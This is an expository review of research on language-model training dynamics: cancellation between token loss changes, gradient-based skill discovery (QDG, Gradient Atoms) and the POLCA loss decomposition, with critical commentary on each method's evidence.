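Mircea and colleagues applied this formula to the loss changes between consecutive checkpoints, with the interval doubling each time. Around the bend, $M$ fell from about 0.75 to 0.5, which by itself would make the improvement 1.5 times smaller. $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself would make the improvement ten times smaller.

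When the mean loss is falling, the increases in loss on some tokens cancel a fraction $D/(2-D)$ of the decreases on others. That fraction is a third when $D$ is 0.5 and about 90% when $D$ is 0.95.

These numbers rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that most token losses had stopped changing, but they don't show that cancellation caused the slowdown. If $M$ stays about the same while the mean improves more slowly, $D$ has to rise, whatever the reason.

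### Opposition between gradients

To look for a cause, Mircea and colleagues applied the same measure to the token gradients, one weight at a time, and averaged the results. In the three-token example, the gradient entries for the first weight are 2, 1 and −1, so the destructive interference for that weight is 0.5. Only one token has a nonzero entry for the second weight, so the interference there is 0. The average over the two weights is 0.25.

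True token gradients take a lot of computation, so Mircea and colleagues mostly used a substitute that groups the gradient's terms by position. The substitute needs less computation but mixes the losses of different targets. They also computed the true gradients for models of up to 144 million parameters. These followed the same pattern, except in the embedding weights, and opposed one another even more strongly than the substitute gradients did.

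Opposition was already high at the start of training and peaked around the time of the bend. At such high levels, even small increases matter. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the net gradient to a tenth of what it was if the total size of the individual gradients stays the same.

Opposition between gradients isn't the only way to get opposite loss effects, because the direction of the update matters too. Two tokens with gradients $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ agree about the direction in which each weight should move. But an update of $(-0.1,+0.1)$ lowers the first token's loss by 0.1 and raises the second's by 0.1. Mircea and colleagues separate the two sources with the formula

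$$1-D = C_g\cdot\frac{C_{u,G}}{C_{u,g}} .$$

Here $C_g$ measures how far the token gradients agree, giving more weight to entries that matter more for the update. The fraction compares the update's alignment with the mean gradient to its alignment with the separate token gradients. In the three-token example, $C_g$ is 0.56 and the fraction is 1, so opposition between gradients accounts for all the cancellation. In the language models tested, $C_g$ fell towards zero around the bend, while the fraction rose and then stayed roughly constant, so most of the cancellation came from opposed gradients.

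The researchers tested the linear approximation behind this calculation by moving the weights in small increments along the next update and recording each token's loss. After the bend, the linear estimates correlated almost perfectly with the actual loss changes.

*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a similar pattern in randomly initialised models trained on time series rather than text. The loss began to fall only when the gradients of 32 held-out series started to align.

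### The size and direction of the update

To first order, the change in the mean loss is also the product of three factors:

$$\Delta L \approx \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\;\lVert\nabla L\rVert\;\cos(\Delta\theta,\nabla L).$$

To first order, the change in the mean loss is the product of the length of the update, the length of the mean gradient, and the cosine of the angle between them. In the three-token example, the lengths are 0.075 and 0.745 and the cosine is −1, so the product is again −0.056. Plain gradient descent always has a cosine of −1 on the batch used to compute the update. For the first Adam step in the same example, $(-0.1,-0.1)$, the cosine is −0.95.

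Larger models improve faster at first mainly because their gradients are longer. They gain most of this advantage in the first 32 updates. The 37-million-parameter model was 0.76 nats ahead of the 14-million one at update 32, but only 0.45 ahead by update 8,192. After the first 32 updates, the advantage in gradient length shrinks by orders of magnitude, and it reverses before the bend. Larger models also take slightly longer steps, but these point less directly along the gradient. Mircea and colleagues attribute these differences to the number of parameters.

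The gradient length in this formula is the length of the mean gradient, so it already reflects cancellation. The three token gradients in the example have an average length of 1.47, about twice the length of their mean. A short mean gradient can come from short token gradients or from long ones that partly cancel.

After the bend, changes in different tokens' losses cancel less in larger models, which fits their faster improvement. But the tokens' gradients oppose each other more in larger models when averaged over all the weights. The paper's explanation is that larger models also have more weights on which the tokens' gradients largely agree, which gives them more directions in which many losses can fall together.

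### Earlier work on opposition within one token's gradient

The idea grew out of *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* (Mircea, Lobacheva and Rish, 2024), a workshop paper about small models that stop improving. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The paper splits the gradient of a single token's loss at the output layer into an "attractive" part, which raises the correct token's logit, and a "repulsive" part, which lowers all the others.

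The logit for each word is the inner product of the model's final activations and that word's vector. If the correct word and its main alternative have nearly identical vectors, moving the activations towards one also moves them towards the other, and the two parts of the gradient nearly cancel. The paper's term for this kind of systematic opposition is *gradient dissent*.

In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, the two parts became completely opposed at about the time the loss stopped improving. This didn't happen in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, which kept improving. But when the researchers measured gradients with respect to the weights instead of the final activations, the two parts were almost completely opposed in every model within the first thousand updates. The larger models kept learning anyway, so strong opposition alone doesn't stop learning.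 The paper leaves open whether the small models ran out of capacity or fell into a bad pattern of training.

Later that year, Mircea, Lobacheva and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Language Model Scaling Laws and Zero-Sum Learning* that the gradients of different tokens also become opposed. This is a separate claim, since a token's attractive and repulsive parts could cancel even if the gradients of different tokens were not opposed.

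### What could cause the opposition

Even a perfect model would show some opposition between tokens. Suppose a colon is followed by "the" 60% of the time and by a line break 40% of the time, and nothing in the context shows which will come. A model can't do better than to assign those probabilities. The gradient on the logit for "the" is then −0.4 when "the" is correct and +0.6 when the line break is correct, and the two cancel when weighted by how often each occurs. The mean gradient is zero at any minimum of the loss, so any remaining token gradients must cancel. Opposition may therefore mean only that the model has learned the easy part of a prediction.

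*Step size.* The colon example comes from *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, which mostly studies image classifiers. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) picked out the training images whose losses changed most in a single step and found pairs of groups with opposed gradients, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. As the loss became more sharply curved, each step overshot, so one group's loss rose while the other's fell, and then the reverse. The mean loss changed little until it suddenly spiked.

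Mircea and colleagues tested whether increasing curvature could explain their results. Curvature along the direction of the update peaked before the bend and then fell, which is evidence against it. But the main experiments didn't vary the peak learning rate separately from model size. When the researchers repeated the runs with a learning rate that declined over training, the bend remained, but the largest model's final loss was 2.69 instead of 2.80, while the smallest model's was only 0.02 lower. The learning rate therefore affects how much a model improves late in training, even if it doesn't explain the bend.

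Noise from small batches could cause cancellation, because an update may help the tokens in its own batch at the expense of others. Mircea and colleagues trained the 144-million-parameter model with batches of 1 million and 4 million tokens, and found no discernible difference between the two batch sizes in how much cancellation occurred from one checkpoint to the next. Batch noise is therefore unlikely to be the main cause over long intervals.

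Over a single update, noise probably matters more. On held-out tokens, cancellation was nearly complete well before the bend, and for a time the mean held-out loss rose after an update. On the update's own batch, cancellation decreased after the bend, especially in larger models. Cancellation was also weaker between checkpoints further apart, as expected if some of the changes were noise that averages out over many updates.

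Other work also suggests that noise becomes more important later in training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the largest batch a model can use efficiently grows during training. Increasing the batch size along the way gave a model with 1 billion parameters a slightly better loss in 43% fewer updates. But *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that the loss on a given token falls at similar times in different training runs, so noise can't explain everything.

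*Capacity.* If skills compete for a limited number of weights, larger models should have less cancellation, and after the bend they do. But preliminary results suggest that the optimizer also affects how much the effects on different tokens cancel, even when model size is fixed. In a comparison at 144 million parameters, AdEMAMix, which gives more weight to old gradients than Adam does, typically produced less cancellation after the bend and faster improvement. With another optimizer, Muon, the bend came at about 1,600 updates instead of 5,700, but training later became unstable.

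The slowdown might not require conflict between tokens. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace it to how models convert logits into probabilities. To give one token nearly all the probability, a model needs large differences between logits. If $\beta$ is the typical size of those differences, the remaining loss in their simplified model is proportional to $1/\beta$ and its gradient to $1/\beta^2$. Because $\beta$ then grows at a rate proportional to $1/\beta^2$, it increases as $t^{1/3}$, where $t$ is training time, and the remaining loss shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$.

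The later losses of Pythia and OLMo models fit this prediction well after the researchers subtract a constant for the loss that more training can't remove. Mircea and colleagues set that constant to zero. A loss that declines steadily towards a positive floor also flattens on logarithmic axes, so part of the bend they measured may come from setting the constant to zero. Their measurements of cancellation don't depend on the fit, but this possibility weakens the case that cancellation explains the slowdown.

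### What cancellation hides

The mean loss gives little indication of which skills a model is learning. If a new skill lowers the loss by 1 nat on 1% of tokens, a rise of about 0.01 nats on each of the other tokens leaves the mean unchanged. Two models can also reach the same mean loss with different abilities. Mircea and colleagues compared checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model from after the bend in its loss curve with checkpoints of the 7-billion model from before or during its own bend. At the same loss, the smaller model's checkpoints typically did better on other tasks.

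Cancellation is also hard to explain under the quanta hypothesis, because in the model of Michaud and colleagues, nothing raises a token's loss again once the network has learned the relevant quantum. The model could still be a reasonable approximation if the rises in loss are temporary noise. But if learning one skill permanently damages another, the theory needs an account of how skills interfere.

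The study of zero-sum learning cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because its measures ignore which tokens' losses rise and which fall. Swapping the loss changes of any two tokens leaves both $D$ and $M$ the same. A high $D$ could mean that training repeatedly lowers the loss on one group of tokens while raising it on another, or that different tokens get worse each time. Finding skills requires tracking individual tokens and checking which ones respond to training in the same way. Even a single token's loss can hide progress, if moving the weights in one direction lowers it while moving them in another raises it.

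## Grouping tokens by their gradients in Pythia-70M

Michaud and colleagues used token gradients to look for quanta in Pythia-70M, the smallest language model in the Pythia suite, without starting from a list of skills. Their method, *Quanta Discovery from Gradients* (QDG), groups tokens with similar gradients, in the hope that each group depends on a single skill.

### Choosing the tokens

QDG starts from tokens that the model already predicts well. Michaud and colleagues took text from the test set of the Pile, the public collection of documents used to train the Pythia models, and kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means Pythia-70M gave the correct token a probability above 90%. They used this threshold because they could not group tokens by the mechanism that predicts them if the model had no such mechanism yet, and because they suspected that tokens with very low losses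 were more likely to be monogenic.

They also removed tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text. Their rule dropped a token if it completed a run of three tokens that had already appeared in the same document. They acknowledge that this misses some copyable tokens. For example, it would keep the second "Lovelace" in "Ada Lovelace wrote the notes that Ada Lovelace signed", because only two tokens in a row repeat. They removed copyable tokens because these are common enough to crowd out other skills, and because QDG had trouble grouping them together in early experiments. This trouble is awkward for the method, since copying by induction heads is one of the best candidates for a quantum.

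From the tokens that remained, they chose 10,000.

### From gradients to clusters

Michaud and colleagues next computed each token's gradient, using only the roughly 19 million weights in the attention layers and in the MLP layers, which process each position separately. They left out the much larger tables that turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into logits at the output, which may reveal more about the input and output than about the computation in between. They also left out the normalization layers, which had been less informative in small experiments.

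QDG then divides each gradient by its own length to get $\hat g_i$, and calculates the cosine of the angle between every pair:

$$C_{ij} = \hat g_i\cdot\hat g_j .$$

Ten thousand tokens form about 50 million pairs. At four bytes per number, the gradients would take up about 760 gigabytes, but the calculation ran for a few hours on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

A cosine can be negative, but the clustering step needs similarities that are zero or more. Michaud and colleagues therefore convert each cosine to an *angular similarity*,

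$$\hat C_{ij} = 1-\frac{\arccos C_{ij}}{\pi},$$

which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular gradients and 0 for opposite ones. In the three-token example, the similarity is 0.75 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.25 between tokens 2 and 3, and 0 between tokens 1 and 3.

This conversion makes tokens with opposed gradients the least similar, even less so than tokens that depend on entirely different weights. But opposed gradients can indicate a shared mechanism. In the earlier example of a colon followed by either "the" or a line break, QDG would tend to separate the two outcomes.

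The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the tokens as a network with links of strength $\hat C_{ij}$. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.spectral_clustering*, the documentation for the software that Michaud and colleagues used, the procedure applies clustering to a projection of the normalized Laplacian. This is the matrix

$$I - D^{-1/2}\,\hat C\,D^{-1/2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that lists the total strength of each token's links. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each token a short list of coordinates, and tokens with strong links to one another end up close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the tokens into $k$ groups around $k$ centres.

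The user has to choose $k$, which the quanta hypothesis doesn't determine. Michaud and colleagues tried many values, but the clusters they describe come from a run with $k = 400$, which gives an average of 25 tokens per cluster.

### Cosines and loss effects

QDG doesn't perform any updates, but its cosines are closely related to the effect matrix. Under plain gradient descent, each cosine is minus the matrix entry for the two tokens, with the sizes of their gradients divided out:

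$$C_{ij} = \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert} = \frac{-E_{ij}}{\sqrt{E_{ii}\,E_{jj}}} .$$

For tokens 1 and 2 in the example, this is 0.067 divided by the square root of 0.133 × 0.067, or 0.71. The same division turns a covariance into a correlation.

Suppose the weights take a small step that lowers token $j$'s loss as fast as possible. The cosine $C_{ij}$ is the resulting fall in token $i$'s loss, as a fraction of the fall from a step of the same length aimed at token $i$. A step aimed at token 2 would lower token 1's loss by 71% as much as a step aimed at token 1. Two tokens tend to land in the same cluster when a step aimed at either would lower the other's loss. For QDG, the step changes only the attention and MLP weights. Including the other weights could change the size of the effect, or even its sign.

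Dividing each gradient by its length discards the sizes of the effects. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit has size $1-p$, and the rest of the token's gradient shrinks with it. All else being equal, a token with $p=0.91$ has a gradient about 900 times as long as one with $p=0.9999$, but QDG gives the two equal weight. This helps find groups by keeping a few tokens with long gradients from dominating, but the clusters don't show which skills an update affected most.

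QDG also keeps only tokens with low loss, which restricts the clusters further. A token with a loss of 0.1 nats can't improve by more than 0.1 nats, and its $1-p$ is below 0.1, compared with 0.98 for a token the model gives a probability of 2%. In an actual update at this checkpoint, most of the movement would come from tokens that QDG leaves out. The cosines also describe hypothetical steps on one token at a time. In the real update, the other tokens in the batch could raise the loss on two tokens in the same cluster.

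QDG therefore finds skills the model already uses, not skills it is learning in that update. A token that the model predicts confidently still has a small gradient, mostly in the weights that currently produce the prediction. The gradient's direction is evidence about the mechanism behind the prediction, but because QDG uses only one checkpoint, it can't show when the model acquired that mechanism or whether it did so suddenly.

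### What the clusters contain

Many but not all of the clusters seem to correspond to a recognizable skill. The simplest clusters involve fixed patterns. In the interview *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud mentions a cluster for the "t" in "don't" and another for the comma after "however".

Other clusters are more abstract. One contains tokens that continue a numbered sequence, where the correct number varies but the rule is the same. Another contains newlines in documents whose lines have a limited length. To predict where such a line will end, the model needs some way to track how long the earlier lines were and how far along the current one is. The cluster is only a set of examples of this behaviour and does not identify the circuit behind it.

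Michaud and colleagues also ran QDG on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They used a looser threshold of 1 bit, which requires the model to give the correct token a probability of only one half, and again grouped 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters. One cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", another contained the comma after an opening phrase such as "A few moments later", and a third contained nouns that had already appeared in the story, such as "wagon" and "letter".

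Most of the Pythia clusters consist of tokens with the same correct answer. Michaud and colleagues read through the clusters and concluded that the tokens usually also shared a coherent reason for that answer, but they didn't measure this with a score. There is reason to expect gradients to group tokens by their answers. The inner product of two token gradients depends partly on how similar their $b$ vectors are, which carry the gradient back from the output. Backpropagation starts from the output vectors of the correct token and its competitors, so two tokens with the same correct answer start with similar $b$ vectors, even if the model arrives at the answer in different ways. Leaving out the gradients of the output table doesn't remove this similarity, because the signal still passes through the table.

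This could also explain the trouble with copying. An induction head may use the same weights to copy "Lovelace" in one document and "hydrogen" in another, but the two signals start out in different directions. QDG can still sometimes group tokens with different answers, as it did with the number sequences and the repeated nouns. Numbers may be an easier case because a model probably gives them similar output vectors.

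Some of the 400 clusters have no apparent theme. The algorithm assigns every token to a cluster, even tokens that don't fit with any others. In *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud suggests that perhaps 200 clusters would be useful starting points for finding circuits.

### Do the cluster sizes follow a power law?

If each cluster corresponds to a quantum, its size should reflect how often predicting text requires that quantum. The quanta hypothesis then predicts that a plot of cluster size against rank on logarithmic axes has a slope of $-(\alpha+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the exponent of the power law by which loss falls with model size. For the six smallest Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues tested, $\alpha$ was about 0.083, so the slope should be about −1.08.

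The shape of the curve depends on the number of clusters, $k$, so Michaud and colleagues plotted the curves for many values of $k$ together and measured the slope of their outer edge, or envelope. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was about −1.24.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tests QDG in two situations where the right answer is known. The first is a network trained on multitask sparse parity with 500 subtasks. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different subtasks, so they contained information about the skills. But the envelope had a slope of about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4.

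The second test used artificial gradients. Each of 1,000 subtasks had its own direction, and the gradients were made by adding random noise to these directions. With 1,000 dimensions and a lot of noise, the size curves sagged and then dropped sharply at the end, like those from Pythia. The slope of the envelope tended to follow the true exponent, with errors of about 0.2.

Michaud and colleagues conclude that the Pythia slope is uncertain by at least 0.2, so the measured value is compatible with the prediction. They also note that some curves don't look like clean power laws, and Michaud calls the result "very tentative" in the interview.

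An error of 0.2 is small relative to the slope but very large relative to $\alpha$. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 means that $\alpha$ is between 0.04 and 0.44. Doubling the number of learned quanta would remove about 3% of the remaining excess loss if $\alpha$ is 0.04, and about 26% if it is 0.44. Theories with very different predictions about how models improve would therefore have passed the test.

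A slope near −1 might not come from quanta. By Zipf's law, the frequency of a word in ordinary text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Since most clusters contain a single correct answer, their sizes could partly reflect how common those answers are. Also, the theory is about how often each quantum is useful in all text, but the sample includes only tokens that a small model predicts confidently and that don't complete a repeated run of three tokens.

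### One cluster per token

Spectral clustering puts each token in exactly one group. This would be reasonable if all tokens were monogenic, which Michaud and colleagues say is probably unrealistic. Choosing tokens with very low losses may help, but a model can also predict a token confidently because several skills support the same answer.

Suppose three tokens have gradients $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The first token depends on one skill, the second on another and the third on both. The third token's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the others, so the clustering algorithm must either group that token arbitrarily with one of the others or give it its own cluster. With 100 skills there are 4,950 possible pairs, so a method that gives each combination its own cluster would produce far more clusters than the model has skills.

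The assignment rule also weakens QDG as evidence for the quanta hypothesis. K-means divides any set of points into separate groups, even if the points are spread evenly. Michaud says in *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability* that the clustering itself enforces the discreteness. Coherent clusters show that gradients contain information about skills, but not that the skills have sharp boundaries.

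### Sparse dictionaries of gradients

One response is to describe each gradient as a combination of several directions instead of assigning it to one group. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, does this with *dictionary learning*, which looks for a set of directions, or *atoms*, such that a few of them are enough to approximate each gradient:

$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_{ij}\,d_j .$$

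Here $d_j$ is an atom and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the amount of it in gradient $i$. A penalty on the coefficients makes most of them zero. In the example above, two atoms, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, would describe all three tokens, and the third token would use both.

Rosser applied the method to whole training documents rather than to individual tokens. The model was Gemma-3 4B IT, an open model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 instruction-response pairs. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Here there were 136 such matrices, with 2.2 million weights in total.

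The gradient of each document's loss has one entry for each of those weights. Rosser kept only its components along 50 directions for each of the 136 matrices, which reduced it to 6,800 numbers. The directions came from EKFAC, the approximation to the curvature of the loss that Grosse and colleagues used for influence functions. Rosser then divided each component by the square root of the curvature in its direction, so that the most sharply curved directions would not dominate.

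This rescaling changes the meaning of similarity. Without the small constant that prevents division by zero, the inner product of two rescaled gradients is

$$\sum_m \frac{(q_m\cdot g_i)(q_m\cdot g_j)}{\lambda_m},$$

where $q_m$ is one of the directions kept and $\lambda_m$ is its curvature. This is the inner product from an influence function, restricted to those directions. Gradient Atoms therefore groups documents by their estimated influence on one another in a trained model, whereas QDG uses the effect of a plain gradient step.

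Rosser scaled all the gradients to the same length, then looked for 500 atoms. With a penalty strength of 0.01, a typical atom appeared in about 2,500 documents and mixed unrelated patterns. At 1.0, every coefficient was zero. The main results use 0.1, where a typical atom appeared in about 100 documents. If the average number of documents per atom is also about 100, each document used about ten atoms on average.

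Rosser scored each atom's *coherence* as the average cosine between the original gradients of the 20 documents that used it most. Only five of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5:

- short factual answers (0.725)
- grammar editing (0.672)
- yes/no classification (0.647)
- simple arithmetic (0.643)
- sorting into several categories (0.614)

Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and the remaining 457 scored below 0.1. Rosser regards most of the atoms as noise or mixtures too broad to interpret. The paper doesn't give the average cosine between randomly chosen documents, which would make the lower scores easier to judge.

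The coherent atoms corresponded to kinds of task, such as arithmetic or classification, rather than subjects such as science or history. Rosser takes this as evidence that gradients reflect shared computational strategies. But a document's gradient combines the gradients of all the tokens in its response. A one-word answer has very few tokens, while an essay mixes hundreds of predictions that may need different skills. Short, formulaic responses would therefore tend to have more similar gradients, which may partly explain why they score highest. Several skills also appear in more than one atom (grammar correction in three, code generation in five), so an atom isn't necessarily an indivisible unit.

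### Steering with the atoms

An atom is a direction in weight space, so researchers can move the model's weights along it and see what happens. Rosser did this for five atoms, using five step sizes in both directions. For each atom there were 100 test questions, of which about 60 invited the behaviour and about 40 were neutral. Simple text patterns, such as lines beginning with a bullet, determined whether a response showed the behaviour. These are the highest and lowest rates across all the settings:

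| Behaviour | Coherence | Before steering | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists is the strongest result, because a random change to the weights is unlikely to make a model write bullets in nearly every response. The decreases are harder to interpret, because a large enough change can suppress almost any behaviour by damaging the model. Rosser reports that the model became incoherent at the largest steps along the yes/no atom. A comparison with steps of the same size in random directions would help, but the paper doesn't include one. Its discussion also states that all five behaviours fell to near zero, although code blocks fell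 only to 28%.

The smallest increases could be due to chance, because a measured rate of around 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and each figure in the table is the best of ten settings. An atom's coherence was a poor predictor of how well it worked for steering. The bulleted-list atom had the largest effect, although its coherence was barely above 0.1.

Steering can show that an atom's label is too narrow. Steering along one atom made the model reply "Okay." instead of asking for missing input, and steering in the opposite direction made its responses longer. Rosser suggests that this atom may control how terse the model is, which would affect many responses unrelated to missing input.

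Gradient Atoms does not require each example to belong to one group, but the user must still choose the number of atoms, and the algorithm will return that many whether or not the model's skills are discrete. Applying it to tokens would require computing a separate gradient for each token, as in QDG. Both methods take their gradients from a model that has finished training, so neither can show which directions in weight space lowered a token's loss during training.

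## Splitting loss changes by token and by direction in weight space

Loss curves can show when a model learned a skill, which QDG can't do because it uses a single checkpoint. If the losses on two tokens drop at the same point in training, both tokens may depend on something the model learned then. However, the loss on a polygenic token depends on several skills. To predict the tens digit in 907 + 526 = 1433, for example, a model has to add the two tens digits and carry a 1 from the ones place. If it learns these skills at different times, the token's curve combines two drops and won't match the curve of a token that needs only one of the skills.

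In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) try to separate such drops with Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). This method divides the change in each token's loss among directions in weight space, on the assumption that different skills move the weights in different directions. It extends Lan and colleagues' Loss Change Allocation (LCA) to single tokens and arbitrary directions. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra tested an earlier version of POLCA on arithmetic in *Loss in the Crowd* (2024).

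This second split can reveal effects that cancel in a token's total. In the three-token example, the update was (−0.067, −0.033), so a held-out token with gradient $(1,-2)$ has a loss effect of zero. But the change in the first weight lowers the token's loss by 0.067, and the change in the second raises it by the same amount.

The effect matrix divides the change in a token's loss among training tokens. POLCA divides it among directions in weight space, so it doesn't show which training tokens were responsible. However, POLCA doesn't need to divide an Adam step among tokens, because it uses only the actual movement of the weights.

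### How POLCA works

POLCA needs a fixed set of directions, called a *basis*. Kangaslahti and colleagues build it from saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they estimate the Hessian of the mean loss (its matrix of second derivatives) from 1,000 or 1,250 training examples. They then add the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, after removing any component along directions already in the basis. They chose sharply curved directions because the examples' gradients vary a lot along them, so each direction might correspond to a distinction the model is learning to make.

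Suppose the weights move by $\Delta\theta$ between two measurements, and $b$ is one of the directions, with length 1. The change in token $i$'s loss due to movement along $b$ is approximately

$$\Delta\ell_{i,b} \approx (b\cdot g_i)(b\cdot\Delta\theta)+\tfrac12\,\lambda_{i,b}\,(b\cdot\Delta\theta)^2 .$$

The first term is the token's gradient along $b$ multiplied by the distance moved along $b$. The second term corrects for curvature, where $\lambda_{i,b}$ is the curvature of the token's own loss along $b$. Calculating this curvature for every token would take too long, so the researchers estimate it from $\lambda_b$, the curvature of the mean loss:

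$$\lambda_{i,b}\approx\lambda_b\;\frac{b\cdot(g_i'-g_i)}{b\cdot(\bar g'-\bar g)} .$$

Here $\bar g$ is the mean gradient, and the primes mark gradients at the end of the interval. If $b$ is still an eigenvector of the mean loss's Hessian, the denominator is roughly $\lambda_b\,(b\cdot\Delta\theta)$. The sum of the two terms then reduces to the distance moved along $b$ times the average of the token's gradients along $b$ at the start and end of the interval. This is a simpler version of the path averaging in LCA.

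The estimate assumes that each token's loss has the same eigenvectors as the mean loss, which Kangaslahti and colleagues say is unlikely. They also say that the curvature term makes little difference in practice. Their appendix reports a cosine similarity of 0.0005 and a distance of 0.99987 between the curves with and without the term. These values support their statement only if the two numbers were swapped.

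The token's *projected loss* along $b$ is the sum of these changes from the start of training. It starts at zero and falls when movement along $b$ helps the model predict the token.

Each measurement covers many updates, although the formula would also work for a single one. In the arithmetic experiment the interval was 20 updates according to the text, but 5 according to a table of settings. In the English experiment it was 200 updates, or about 1.6 million training tokens. The measurements therefore show the net change over each interval, and any movement back and forth within it cancels.

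The last step is to cluster the projected loss curves separately for each direction, so a token can belong to different clusters along different directions. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of similar curves and leaves out tokens that don't fit. Unlike the algorithm in QDG, it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but the user has to set a minimum cluster size.

Before clustering, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard any direction along which the mean projected loss rose over training. For each remaining direction, they discard the tokens whose projected loss rose. This second filter removed an average of 47% of the tokens in the arithmetic experiment and 53% in the English one. Movement along the direction made the losses on these tokens worse, possibly as a side effect of improving other tokens, so the filter removes much of the evidence about which skills conflict.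 Kangaslahti and colleagues instead take the arithmetic figure as a sign that any given direction is irrelevant to learning many examples.

### Carrying in three-digit addition

The arithmetic experiment used a three-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters, trained for 10,000 updates to add three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed the losses on 1,250 test sums, each with four output digits, along 50 directions. They knew in advance each digit's place in the answer and whether it required a carry from the place to its right.

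Clustering the undecomposed losses mostly separated the digits by place, but it didn't separate carries from other digits. Carries made up at most 51% of any cluster. If the digits in the sums are random, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits need a carry, so 51% is close to what a cluster would contain by chance.

Clustering the projected losses worked much better. One cluster along the first direction consisted almost entirely of thousands digits, and 90% of the tokens in one cluster along the second direction were carries. The best cluster along any direction was 97% carries.

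The researchers also measured how often a cluster had a *hidden breakthrough*, meaning a sudden change after the mean loss had levelled off, at about update 1,000. They date the breakthrough in a curve $f$ by finding the time $t$ that maximizes

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)],$$

with $\Delta$ set to 100 updates. If the average of these times over a cluster is later than update 1,000, they count the cluster as having a hidden breakthrough. The table compares the different ways of dividing the loss. The recall figures are for the cluster with the highest share of carries, and leave out the tokens that HDBSCAN rejected.

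| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries | Share of all carries found (recall) | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecomposed loss | 51% | 77% | 0% |
| Change in undecomposed loss | 52% | 96% | 0% |
| LCA on 50 individual weights | 79% | 77% | 2% |
| Squared gradient along the Hessian directions | 66% | 95% | 28% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 66% | 3% |
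| POLCA, Hessian directions from shuffled checkpoints | 86% | 70% | 30% |
| POLCA, Hessian directions, no curvature term | 95% | 77% | 31% |
| POLCA, Hessian directions | 97% | 74% | 36% |

The comparison somewhat favours POLCA. The figure for each decomposed method is the best result over many directions, while the undecomposed losses were clustered only once. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings that worked best on arithmetic, and chose the Hessian directions over several alternatives for the same reason. Still, every cluster had to contain at least 150 tokens, so a share of 97% is far too high to be due to chance.

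The paper doesn't report how closely the projected changes along the 50 directions add up to the actual change in each token's loss, so it is less clear how much the directions explain. The plot for the second direction extends to about −4 nats, which appears to be more than the tokens' losses could have fallen in total. Either movement along other directions raised the same losses, or errors in the estimates accumulated over hundreds of intervals.

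### Grammatical patterns in English

For the English experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia for 14,000 updates and tracked the losses on 12,600 test tokens. They say they used 30 directions taken 750 updates apart, but a run of this length allows only 18 at that spacing.

No one knows the true skills, so the researchers labelled the clusters using parts of speech. Software tagged each token and the three tokens before it. At each of the four positions, the label listed the fewest tags that covered 70% of the cluster. The researchers called a label simple if it needed no more than two tags. They then refined the labels by hand after looking at the most frequent tokens and the ten examples closest to the cluster's centre.

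After they removed four directions along which the mean projected loss rose, 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The clusters included:

- the word "of"
- commas after a parenthetical phrase
- repeated line breaks
- parts of foreign names
- nouns inside noun phrases

Clustering the undecomposed losses produced only two groups. One contained the padding that fills unused space at the end of a document, and the other continuations of nouns split into several tokens.

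Along one direction, the projected losses of two clusters roughly mirrored each other. One cluster contained appositives (phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "A diaeresis, a type of diacritic"), and the other contained similar phrases that weren't, such as items in a list. The falls in one cluster were generally larger than the rises in the other. Mircea and colleagues' measures of cancellation can't provide this kind of evidence.

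The labels describe how the text looks, and tokens with the same label may depend on different skills. Commas after a parenthetical phrase could form a cluster simply because they share the same correct answer, and QDG has this problem too. The templates also can't describe a skill such as recalling a fact or tracking who is speaking. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge this, and think the directions without a simple label probably contain other interpretable clusters. That is plausible, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

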